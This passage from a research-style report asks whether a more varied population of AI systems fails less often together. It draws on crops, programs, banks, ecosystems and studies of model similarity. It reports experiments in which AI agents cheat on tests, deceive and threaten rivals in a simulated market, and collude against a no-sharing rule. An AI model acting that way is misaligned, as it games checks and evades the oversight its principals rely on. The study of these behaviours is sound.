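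This comparison rests on reasoning about each technique, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. It doesn't give probabilities, so its results can't go into the formula. But it supports their advice that researchers should often prefer a safeguard with different weaknesses to a more reliable one that shares the weaknesses of existing safeguards. Suppose an existing safeguard misses 10% of dangerous actions. Adding one that misses 5%, all of which the first also misses, leaves 5% undetected. Adding an independent one that misses 20% leaves 2% undetected.

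### What the model leaves out

So far each system's chance of failing has stayed at 0.1, but making a population more varied could change it, for instance if the new systems come from less careful developers. How much this matters depends on the threshold:

- If one failure is enough, independent systems are as safe as the copies only if each has about a 0.01 chance of failing, so they have to be roughly ten times safer.
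- If the harm needs three failures, independent systems lose their advantage once their chance of failing rises from 0.10 to about 0.12.
- If all ten must fail, independent systems do better than the copies until each has a 0.79 chance of failing.

The argument for variety therefore holds up very well for harms that happen only if every system fails, but it is easily undermined for harms that happen if only a few do.

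The systems in the model also don't affect one another. In practice, one system might stop another's failure or spread it, for example by passing on corrupted data. If a failure in the independent population had more than about a 15% chance of spreading to all the other systems, total failure would be more likely in that population than among the copies. Failures may spread less easily between different systems, but a varied population also has more first failures that could spread.

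People can learn from small failures, but the copies never have any because they all fail together. The ten independent systems have one or two failures in 58% of years and three or more in 7%. If it takes three failures to cause the harm, there are about eight years with only a warning for every year with a disaster. If one failure is enough, variety gives no such warning.

Attackers can learn too. In Lohn's model, an attacker who keeps the benefit of every defence already broken needs on average only about 27 failed attempts to get past three defences that each fail 10% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the attacker would need about 1,000 for a 63% chance of success. Defenders then rely mainly on noticing the attacker before the last defence falls. Lohn calculates that 15 defences can keep the chance of a breach by 100,000 such attackers below 5%, if each defence takes an average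 of 20 attempts to break and defenders detect 5% of attempts. Repairing a weakness after one attack also protects against other attackers who know about it, a further advantage for defenders that Lohn leaves out.

Finally, the model counts failures, not damage. If damage is proportional to the number of failures, the independent systems and the copies do equal damage on average. If damage grows faster than the number of failures, as when every hospital's AI system fails at once, the copies do more. For example, if damage grows with the square of the number of failures in a year, the copies cause an average of 10 units of damage a year and the independent systems cause 1.9.

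If the first failure does harm that nobody can undo, later failures can't add to it, so the copies do less damage. The independent systems would then cause the disaster after about a year and a half on average, and the copies after ten years. Over 30 years, even the copies would have a 96% chance of causing it.

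## What do farms, ecosystems, software and banks show?

So far this report has treated the correlation between failures as a number to put into a formula. Crops, software and banks give some idea of how often failures coincide in practice and how far variety reduces the overlap. Ecosystems are relevant to another part of the dispute, because ecologists have worked out when a large collection of interacting parts becomes unstable.

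### Mixed crops and disease

Farmers in Yunnan, in southwest China, grow a valuable glutinous rice that is very susceptible to rice blast, a fungal disease. In 1998 and 1999, researchers from China and the International Rice Research Institute tested whether planting it among a resistant hybrid would protect it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2001) describe a repeating pattern of one row of glutinous rice to four of hybrid. Five townships took part in 1998 and ten in 1999, according to Just Food. Rice Today reports that blast became 94% less severe and the yield of glutinous rice rose by 89%. By the end of the experiment, farmers had stopped using fungicides. Mew, Borromeo and Hardy (2001), in *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management*, describe the method as a widespread farming practice.

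A calculation shows how mixing can have such a large effect. Suppose each diseased plant in a uniform field infects three others. In a mixed field where only one plant in five is susceptible and spores land at random, each diseased plant infects only 0.6 others on average. If each outbreak starts with one diseased plant, the tenth round brings about 59,000 new infections in the uniform field, while the outbreak in the mixed field has almost certainly died out. But a little variety may not be enough. If half the plants were susceptible, each diseased plant would still infect 1.5 others on average and the disease would keep spreading.

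The experiment doesn't fully separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of growing more resistant plants. A field of hybrid rice alone would probably have had little blast, but it would have produced no glutinous rice. In later trials, the hybrid also had 30% to 40% less blast when grown among glutinous rice, which suggests that mixing itself helped. But ECHOcommunity notes that some pairs of varieties failed to control the disease, and that the taller glutinous plants may have yielded more partly because they got more light. For AI, this suggests that replacing vulnerable models with robust ones may work better than mixing the two, unless the vulnerable ones do something the robust ones can't.

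Gibson and Nguyen (2020), in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites*, combined the results of 102 studies, counting disease-causing microbes as parasites.

| Kind of study | Number of studies | Parasitism in more diverse populations |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments with crops | 55 | About 50% lower |
| Experiments with other hosts | 25 | About 20% lower |
| Surveys of wild populations | 22 | No consistent difference |

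The effect is stronger in crops, probably in part because breeders know which diseases each variety resists and can choose varieties that complement one another. In the wild, cause and effect can also run the other way. Heavy parasitism can make a population more diverse, because parasites that mainly attack the most common type of host leave more of the rare types alive. A survey of AI systems could be misleading for the same reason. If companies switch to a mixture of models after an attack, those with the most variety may also have had the most attacks.

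Variety also protects better against some parasites than others. *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model* (Paplauskas, 2026) analysed 211 comparisons from studies of animals and bacteria. More diverse populations suffered significantly less from parasites that infect only one host species. For parasites that infect several species, the estimates were in the same direction but too uncertain to establish an effect. A mixture of AI models should likewise protect well against an attack that relies on a quirk of one model, but poorly against one that works on most of them.

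### Programs that different people wrote

Engineers have tried to use variety deliberately in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, the majority should almost never be wrong. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

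Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million new inputs. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, so a shared classroom doesn't explain the overlap. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180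 degrees. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some inputs are hard for everybody.

Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Knight and Leveson's original conclusion was fairly modest. They warned that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, but didn't reject it, and they cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs.

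Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, of which 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Much of the overlap came from one geometrical mistake. The programs had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

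Using a different tool made little difference. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of those from the same tool failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those from different tools.

Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted a failure whenever at least two of the three were wrong. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Voting removed mistakes that only one program in a group made, including those of the worst program, which failed 10,469 times. Mistakes shared by two or more programs remained, and the groups that failed at all failed 416 times on average.

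The same data show how variety can hurt. Three different programs make an average total of about 1,162 mistakes per million inputs. Even if all three were wrong on each of the 131 inputs where the majority failed, their mistakes would fall on 1,162 − 2 × 131 = 900 different inputs. So if a single mistake were enough to cause harm, three different programs would cause harm on at least 900 inputs per million, compared with 387 for three copies of one program.

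Using one of the 27 programs that never failed would be better still, but nobody could have identified them from the 200 tests, because all 48 programs passed.

### Many computers with one component in common

In 2003 the security researcher Dan Geer and six colleagues warned that Microsoft's dominance left most of the world's computers open to the same attacks. Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider replied in 2009 that this warning was too simple, because a monoculture is easier to configure correctly and many attacks exploit poor configuration. They favoured keeping a monoculture but automatically varying details of each copy, such as where it stores data in memory, so that an attack on one copy would fail on another. Giving copies of an AI model different instructions is a little like this, but every copy still has any flaw that is in the weights.

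A shared component can also fail without an attacker. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The airlines and hospitals had different owners, staff and programs, but they used the same security software. Anyone who counted the organisations would have greatly overestimated how independent they were. AI products from different companies could fail together in the same way if they are built on one model.

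Updating a few thousand computers first would probably have exposed the fault and spared the rest. Developers can therefore get part of the benefit of variety by releasing changes gradually, even if every computer eventually runs the same software. This works for faults that show up quickly, but not for a model that misbehaves only in rare situations.

### When interaction makes a system unstable

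In the 1960s some ecologists believed that ecosystems with more species and more links between them were more stable. In 1972 Robert May showed that the opposite is true of systems assembled at random. In his model, each species would recover from a small disturbance if it lived alone. Some pairs of species also affect each other, and each effect is equally likely to help or harm. The Allesina Lab, a group of theoretical ecologists, gives the condition for stability as

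σ√(SC) < 1.

S is the number of species, C is the chance that any two of them interact, and σ is the standard deviation of the interaction effects, relative to how strongly each species regulates itself. If the left side is above 1, a large system will almost certainly not return to its previous balance after a small disturbance.

If C is 0.1 and σ is 0.3, an ecosystem with 100 species is stable, because 0.3 × √10 = 0.95, and one with 150 species is unstable, because the result is 1.16. The limit is about 111 species. Halving the strength of the effects raises it to about 444.

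If S is the number of AI systems, the formula supports the view that a larger population is more dangerous, as long as the systems interact as much as before. It gives much less support to the view that variety is dangerous, because S counts interacting parts, which could all be copies. Copies may even be less stable, because they tend to react in the same way. For example, if 100 trading systems all affect one another with a strength of 0.02, and the effects are randomly positive or negative, the left side of May's formula is 0.02 × √100 = 0.2, far below the limit. But if each system sells because the others are selling, the effects add up. The total effect on each system is then 99 × 0.02 = 1.98, and stability requires it to be below 1.

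The kind of interaction also matters. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2012) found that predator–prey relationships make a system more stable, while competition and mutual help make it less stable. If the effects in the earlier example follow a normal distribution, the limit of 111 species rises to about 840 when every interaction is between predator and prey, and falls to about 40 when every interaction is either competition or mutual help. An AI monitor that slows another system down when it becomes too active is more like a predator, while trading systems that imitate one another are more like species that help each other.

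Rainforests contain far more species than May's formula seems to allow. One reason may be that they were not assembled at random. Haldane and May's *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* points out that today's ecosystems are the survivors of a long evolutionary process. A new population of AI agents has had no such history, so the random model may fit it better than it fits a forest. But instability in May's sense only means that the old balance doesn't return. The result could be a market crash or a harmless reshuffling of jobs among the agents.

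### Banks that diversify in the same way

Haldane, an economist at the Bank of England, and May applied this kind of thinking to banks after the financial crisis that began in 2007. A bank can reduce its own risk by holding many kinds of asset. But if every bank does so, they all end up with similar assets and may fail together. Haldane and May draw on work by Nicholas Beale and colleagues, who also studied this tension.

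In Haldane and May's simplest model, there are N banks and N kinds of asset. Each asset has a small chance ε of losing so much value that a bank holding nothing else would fail. If each bank holds a different asset, each fails with probability ε, and all fail with probability ε^N. If every bank holds an equal share of every asset, all fail with probability N^N × ε^N / N!, and none fails alone. The table gives the results for five banks with ε = 0.1.

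| | Each bank holds a different asset | Every bank holds all five assets |
|---|---|---|
| A given bank fails | 0.1 | 0.00026 |
| At least one bank fails | 0.41 | 0.00026 |
| At least four banks fail | 0.00046 | 0.00026 |
| All five banks fail | 0.00001 | 0.00026 |

If every bank holds all five assets, each bank is nearly 400 times less likely to fail, but all five are 26 times more likely to fail together. Haldane and May emphasise the danger of total failure. But the identical banks are less likely to reach any given number of failures up to four, so in this example different banks are better only if the fifth failure is far worse than the fourth.

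The identical banks do so well because the assets lose value independently. A crash in all five assets at once would act like a shared flaw and bring down all five banks under either arrangement.

An AI agent that consults five models before acting is like a bank that holds five assets. It should make fewer mistakes than an agent that relies on one model, if the models have different weaknesses. But if every company's agent consults the same five models, the mistakes that remain will happen at every company at once.

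Haldane and May argue that banks made the financial system fragile before the financial crisis by becoming more alike. Banks came to depend on the same sources of funding, bought similar assets and used the same models to manage their risks, and each choice made sense for the individual bank. The direct evidence is thin. They observe that the five largest banks had become more concentrated and were in much more trouble than the five largest hedge funds, but they call this tentative.

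Connections between banks can also either contain losses or spread them. If a failed bank can't repay loans of 100 and each lender has 20 in reserve, ten equal lenders lose 10 each and survive, while two lose 50 each and fail. More connections help in this case, though a loss large enough to overwhelm all ten lenders would bring down more banks. Failures can also spread through falling asset prices. A failing bank may have to sell assets cheaply, which lowers their price and weakens every other bank that holds them. Each new failure leads to more selling, but the failures spread more slowly when banks hold different assets. Haldane and May consider falling asset prices almost certainly a more important danger than losses on loans between banks.

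*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents that share one model. Adding agents averages out their separate mistakes but not a flaw in the shared model.

Nagaraj and Lee, both economists in the Federal Reserve system, add that attackers may prefer a widely used model because one successful attack reaches more firms. They also expect firms to spend too little on prevention, since much of the benefit goes to others. They conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance, because monitoring won't help against an action that nobody can stop or undo. The claim about monitoring rests partly on their model's assumption that review can't stop the irreversible action. Their numbers are illustrative, so estimating the size of the danger requires other evidence, such as experiments with AI agents in simulated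 markets.

### What decides whether variety helps

| Case | What causes the harm | Effect of variety |
|---|---|---|
| Rice in Yunnan | A disease that spreads from plant to plant | Helped |
| Parasites with several host species | An attacker that can infect many types | Uncertain |
| Three programs that vote | Two programs wrong on the same input | Helped, except against shared mistakes |
| Three programs that act alone | One program wrong | Hurt |
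| Random ecosystems | A disturbance that grows through interaction | Depends on how the parts react to one another |
| Five banks in the simple model | All five fail | Helped |
| Five banks in the simple model | One to four fail | Hurt |

Variety helped most against an attacker or flaw that threatened many systems, and only where those systems were not all equally vulnerable to it. Dense interaction among systems could make matters worse with or without variety. Variety did harm when one failure was enough to cause the harmful event. People who fear a single disastrous AI system have this case in mind.

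When people compare AI systems to crops, they assume that the danger comes from outside and the AI systems are the ones at risk. One sick plant does little harm, so farmers can accept a greater chance of losing a few. But someone who fears a varied AI population is comparing AI systems to the disease. A more varied population of fungi is more likely to include a strain that can infect a resistant rice, which is bad for the farmer. It is hard to tell from the research on parasites how much worse varied parasites are than uniform ones. In Paplauskas's data, nearly all the comparisons with uniform parasites came from laboratories, while most of those with varied parasites came from the field, so other differences between the two settings could explain the results.

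The amount of harm that one failure can do also matters. Dividing the AI market among ten models would limit the damage from any one flaw if its harm is proportional to the number of copies that have it. But if a single copy can help someone release a pathogen, it doesn't matter that the model has only a tenth of the market.

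## How different are today's AI systems from one another?

The claim that variety makes AI dangerous assumes that AI systems are, or will become, about as varied as people. Today's models are much more alike than people are in their mistakes, answers and stated values. Their conduct varies more, and in one test some models cheated every time while others never did.

### Measuring shared mistakes

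Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so researchers compare models on the questions both get wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both missed a multiple-choice question. It uses two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and one with 349.

Each question on the smaller leaderboard has three wrong answers, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same answer a third of the time if they chose at random. In fact, they did so 60% of the time. On the larger leaderboard, models that were both wrong picked the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

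Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Answer keys can also contain mistakes. When the key is wrong, two excellent models will give the same correct answer and both be marked incorrect.

Accuracy mattered more than the developer on the smaller leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, coming from the same company raised the rate at which they gave the same answer by only about 2 percentage points. Kim and colleagues' regression predicts a rate of 74% for two models that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average, even if they come from different companies. One such pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

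A second measure corrects for chance agreement. Let c_obs be the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp the share we would expect if their errors were independent. Error consistency is then

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

The score k is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always match. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If two models with that accuracy instead match on 91%, k is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

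Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to include the probability each model gives to each option. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. The more accurate the models, the more similar their mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Models used as judges also gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after allowing for accuracy.

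The third measure is the effective number of distinct models. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, their combined verdict is about as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges with an average correlation of 0.36 were worth about 2.6. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as n grows. With a correlation of 0.36, even a million judges would be worth fewer than three.

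### Does a different developer help?

The obvious remedy is to have a model from another family do the checking. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families. Pairs of models judged the same claims, and the researchers counted false agreement, which occurs when both models accept the same false claim. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate of false agreement is

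p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.36. Both then accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. A modest gain in accuracy can therefore reduce shared errors more than a fairly large gain in variety.

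Gorbett and colleagues also looked inside the models, since two models might write the same wrong answer while representing the claim differently. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate whether a claim is true. False agreement fell from 13.3% with written answers to 9.1% with probes, but only because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers (0.28 compared with 0.25), so the probes didn't show the models to be more independent than their written answers suggested.

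With one type of probe, pairing models across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing particular pairs is a better way to choose a reviewer than relying on the developer's name. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the six models that had it, and models that reason before they answer might do better.

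A reviewer that shares some of the errors of the system it checks can still be very useful. In the worked example, such a reviewer lets through about 10% of false claims, while a copy with exactly the same errors would let through 20%.

### Are models as varied as people?

Shared mistakes on tests with right answers might only mean that some questions are hard. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used requests with no right answer, such as writing a metaphor about time. They scored pairs of answers on how similar they were in meaning. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, while answers from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82.

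Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that unrelated requests are a poor baseline. They found that two answers to the same request typically score about 0.7 even if their ideas are quite different, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request. Some remains, because the original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also pointed out that nobody had checked how varied people's answers would be. (About 80% of the time metaphors they collected from models involved a river, but people have been comparing time to a river since antiquity.)

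Several later studies compare AI models with people. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) gave people and models the same open-ended prompts in several languages. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a tree, a tool, a vegetable and so on, and compared their answers with lists that American students had produced about two decades earlier. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 24 model configurations and 108 people in China to settle 42 disputes, such as who owns a necklace that one person made from another's gold.

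| What the researchers compared | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of open-ended answers | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Share giving the most common one-word answer | 75% | 34% |
| Effective number of one-word answers | 2.2 | 8.9 |
| Average similarity of judgments about ownership | 0.83 | 0.70 |

The effective number of answers is roughly the number of equally common answers that would give the same spread. In Parikh's census, 95% of the models' answers for a tree were "oak", compared with 31% of the students'. In the ownership disputes, the models' judgments had about a third of the variance of the people's.

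People's answers were sometimes more alike than the models', as with the open-ended answers in Basque. When asked to name a country, two thirds of the students named their own, while the models named many different ones. But the human samples in the census and the ownership study each came from a single country, so people as a whole are probably more varied than the table suggests.

Models' stated values are similar too. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten models with 47 people. Among nine of the models, every pair of value profiles had a correlation above 0.85. The tenth, Google's Gemini, had an average correlation of 0.70 with the others. The people's profiles varied widely. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to an international survey and found that the models clustered at the edge of the human range. That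 finding rests largely on a two-dimensional map of ten-dimensional data, and such a map can distort distances.

AI models with similar values can still prioritize them differently. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes more than 300,000 scenarios in which twelve leading models had to choose between values. The model families differed systematically in which values they prioritized.

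### Shared mistakes are not shared dispositions

Two models that fail at the same geometry problems can still differ in disposition, with one cheating whenever it can and the other never cheating. Models' stated values are also a weak guide to their behavior, so researchers have to observe what models do to learn their dispositions. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, the correlation between the values that models reported and their choices in everyday scenarios was 0.32, compared with 0.41 for people.

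*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The agents used 13 models and sent one another 2,583 emails. The researchers classified 12.6% of these as misconduct, mostly false statements of fact, with some manipulation, threats and proposals to fix prices. The misconduct rate for individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%.

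| Developer | Models | Average rate of misconduct | Standard deviation among its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 15.2% | 12.7 points |
| Google | 4 | 11.9% | 4.6 points |
| OpenAI | 3 | 11.2% | 12.8 points |

The standard deviation within a family averaged 10 points, while the standard deviation between the family averages was only 2.2. Knowing who made a model therefore gave little idea of how it would behave. The second figure is smaller partly because averaging several models hides their differences. If the developer made no difference and models varied by 10 points, the averages of groups this small would differ by about 5 points. The observed 2.2 is below that, so the results give no sign that the developer matters, but three averages are too few to rule it out. Some of the variation between models is also chance, since one model sent only 21 emails.

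A larger study found that an AI system's behavior does depend somewhat on its developer. In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026) gave 44 versions of six model families 60 attempts each at small programming tasks. In every task, one automatic test contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass all the tests only by cheating. Agents cheated in 64% of attempts, and the rates for individual versions ranged from 0% to 100%. About 12% of the variation in cheating was between families, 30% was between versions of the same family, and the rest was between attempts by the same version. All six versions of Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, cheated in at least 78% of attempts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 cheated in 80% of attempts, while the next version in the study, Claude Opus 5, cheated in one of its 60.

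Versions released in the first half of 2026 cheated 74% of the time on average, while later versions cheated 45% of the time. The later versions also differed much more from one another, because some had almost stopped cheating while others continued. Someone who measured only this variety might have thought the population was getting more dangerous.

These experiments show that dispositions can vary widely among models that make similar mistakes. But cheating on a programming test is very different from helping to kill people, and 60 attempts are too few to reveal a rare tendency, since a version that never cheated in them could still have a true rate of almost 5%. The any-failure argument depends on tendencies that may appear once in a million attempts, and nobody has measured how those vary from model to model.

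It is also hard to say whether models' behavior is as varied as people's. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play a game in which companies race to develop AI and can go faster by taking risks. The models varied less than people who had played the same game, but they did not share a strategy. Two models that took risks equally often could respond quite differently to a rival's last move or to falling behind. Some models also lost track of the state of the game, so some of the apparent variety may be confusion.

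### Which way is the population moving?

The AI population looks varied when counted by models. Kim and colleagues report that a single Hugging Face leaderboard listed more than 2,000 models in 2025. Parikh's 105 models came from more than twenty developers, all available through one commercial service, OpenRouter. But neither count includes how much people use each model or how many copies are running. Parikh expects that weighting the models by use would make the major developers' assistants, which give some of the most conventional answers, even more dominant.

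More copies of the same model add very little variety. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model interpreted the same kinds of sentence many times, with its randomness set to a level that people often assume will imitate human variation. For one kind of sentence, the model gave the maximum rating every time. The paper concludes that repeated runs show noise around a single fixed judgment, whereas people differ because they interpret the sentences differently.

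**New versions** from the leading developers do not all change in the same direction. Parikh found that the answers of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conventional over successive releases, while some recent Claude models moved the other way. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight runs, while most models chose cheddar and apple. The difference is trivial, but it comes from the model rather than from chance.

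**Personas**, which are roles that a user or company assigns in a prompt, mostly change the surface of a model's output. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to act as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of variety more than tripled, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Asking for something unusual also produces limited variety. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. Personas that concern an agent's aims or its view of its rivals can change its behavior more, though they don't remove the underlying model's blind spots. In some of Pham and colleagues' races, such personas changed how an agent's position affected its willingness to take risks.

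**Memory** can make copies of a model act differently because each copy remembers different events. In the vending-machine simulation, agents that had recently received a dishonest or otherwise improper email from a competitor had 1.65 times the odds of replying in kind. Two copies that had dealt with different competitors could therefore behave quite differently, although each might well have acted as the other did in its place. No one knows how different copies could become after years of separate memories.

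**Altered models** probably offer the most scope for real variety, though some of their apparent variety is only randomness. Parikh's census includes a group of "persona- and community-tuned" models, which gave some of the most unusual answers. On average, their answers were about half as likely to match other models' answers as those of a leading American model. But much of the difference disappeared when Parikh turned the randomness down. One of these models, WizardLM-2, went from among the most unusual of the 105 to the most conventional. Its most likely answers were the same as the other models', but it had given less likely ones more often.

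Fine-tuning can also make models more alike. Developers of open models sometimes publish the intermediate stages of training, which allowed Parikh to see where the similarity appears. In one such model, the first round of fine-tuning raised the share of answers that matched the most common answer in the census from 23% to 54%. (Part of that rise came from the model learning to answer questions at all.)

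Fine-tuning that changes conduct matters more for safety. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured how fine-tuning on various datasets changed eight kinds of bad behaviour. About 77.5% of the variation lay along a single dimension, on which all eight tended to rise or fall together. Deception departed from this pattern most often. If this holds more widely, people who alter models will produce a population that varies a lot in how badly its members behave, but less in the ways they misbehave. That would increase the chance of extremely bad behaviour more than it would widen the range of possible harms.

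Altered models are also likely to keep many of the mistakes of the models they were made from. On the smaller of Kim and colleagues' leaderboards, two related Llama models from Meta, one of which can also process images, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. If many people altered the same few open-weight models, the resulting systems could therefore vary in their dispositions but share blind spots. Such a population would be more likely to include a dangerous system, and its other members would be less able to notice what that system was doing.

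## What happens when similar and different AI agents are put together?

Today's models share many mistakes but differ more in their behavior, so it isn't obvious how much mixing them would reduce harm. Several research groups have tested this by varying the models in teams of AI agents. Mixing reduced harm in some experiments and made no noticeable difference in others, depending partly on how much of one another's work the agents saw.

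### Rule-breaking in mixed groups

In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) built a game in which many copies of a model take the same four-question quiz. Each copy has notes that contain two of the answers, and a rule forbids sharing. The copies can all write on a public wiki, but it has no search function or list of pages, so a copy can read another's page only by guessing its exact title. The collusion rate is the share of missing answers that copies get right after reading them on another copy's page. The answers are random numbers, so no copy could know them from training.

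Among five open-weight models, the average collusion rate rose from 17% with two copies to 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. Suppose each copy that has an answer has a chance π of posting it under the title that a given reader tries. If h copies have the answer, the reader finds it with probability

1 − (1 − π)^h.

This is the any-failure formula again. With π = 0.1, the chance is 10% if one copy has the answer and 57% if eight do.

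Tan and colleagues then mixed two models, Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. All 11 mixtures colluded less than the weighted average of the single-model groups. In mixtures with equal numbers of each model, collusion was below that average by 15 percentage points with four agents, 11 with eight and 6 with 16.

The two models name pages differently. Two Gemma copies would choose the same title 64% of the time and two Qwen copies 30%, but one of each would match only 5% of the time. If a fraction x of the group is Gemma, the chance that two random agents choose the same title falls below the weighted average by

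x(1 − x) × Σ(p_t − q_t)².

Here p_t and q_t are the shares of each model's choices that go to title t, and the sum runs over all titles. The result can't be negative, so mixing never raises the matching rate above the weighted average. For an even mixture of Qwen and Gemma, the matching rate is 26% instead of 47%.

In a mixed group, each model's copies collude about as often as they would in a smaller group of their own. In a group with four copies of each model, Qwen copies colluded 40% of the time and Gemma copies 50%, close to the 37% and 52% for four copies alone. Mixing two models evenly therefore protects about as well as halving the population. Halving reduces collusion less in a large population, where the rate has begun to level off. Qwen colluded 78% of the time with 64 copies and 87% with 128. If this pattern holds at that size, replacing half of 128 Qwen copies with another model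 would lower the remaining copies' rate by only about nine percentage points.

The choice of model affected collusion more than mixing models did. With 128 copies, the five models' collusion rates ranged from 13% to 93%. In groups of 16, copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded while the rule was in force, but colluded 55% of the time without it. A group of eight Qwen and eight Gemma agents colluded about 62% of the time, the same as 16 Qwen copies, so replacing all the Gemma copies with Qwen would have had the same effect as replacing half.

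The game also makes mixing look more useful than it might be elsewhere. Different naming habits stop agents from finding each other's pages only if they have to guess the names. On a site with a search box, a Qwen copy could easily find a Gemma copy's page.

### Models that learn from one another's output

AI systems now write much of the text that later systems learn from, and a model trained repeatedly on its own output gets worse. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether a group of models degrades less than a single model. They divided a fixed body of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and trained each copy on its share, which made the copies differ. In each later round, they pooled the group's output, divided it again and trained the models on it. They measured how well the models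 predicted real Wikipedia text.

A single model did best over the first two rounds because it had learned from all the text, while each model in a group had learned from only a fraction. But over ten rounds, groups of four had the best average score. When Hodel and West used a model nearly three times as large, the best group size after ten rounds rose to 16. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text in every round narrowed the differences between groups but did not change the pattern.

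Part of the advantage may have nothing to do with variety. In a larger group, each model trains on less text, which slows the damage once the text is bad. Hodel and West ran further tests and concluded that this doesn't explain the whole effect. Their models were thousands of times smaller than today's leading ones. They measured a gradual loss of accuracy across a whole population, which is the kind of failure that people who favour variety expect it to help with most. The result therefore fits the argument for variety but is little evidence about a single disastrous system.

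### Teams whose members read one another's work

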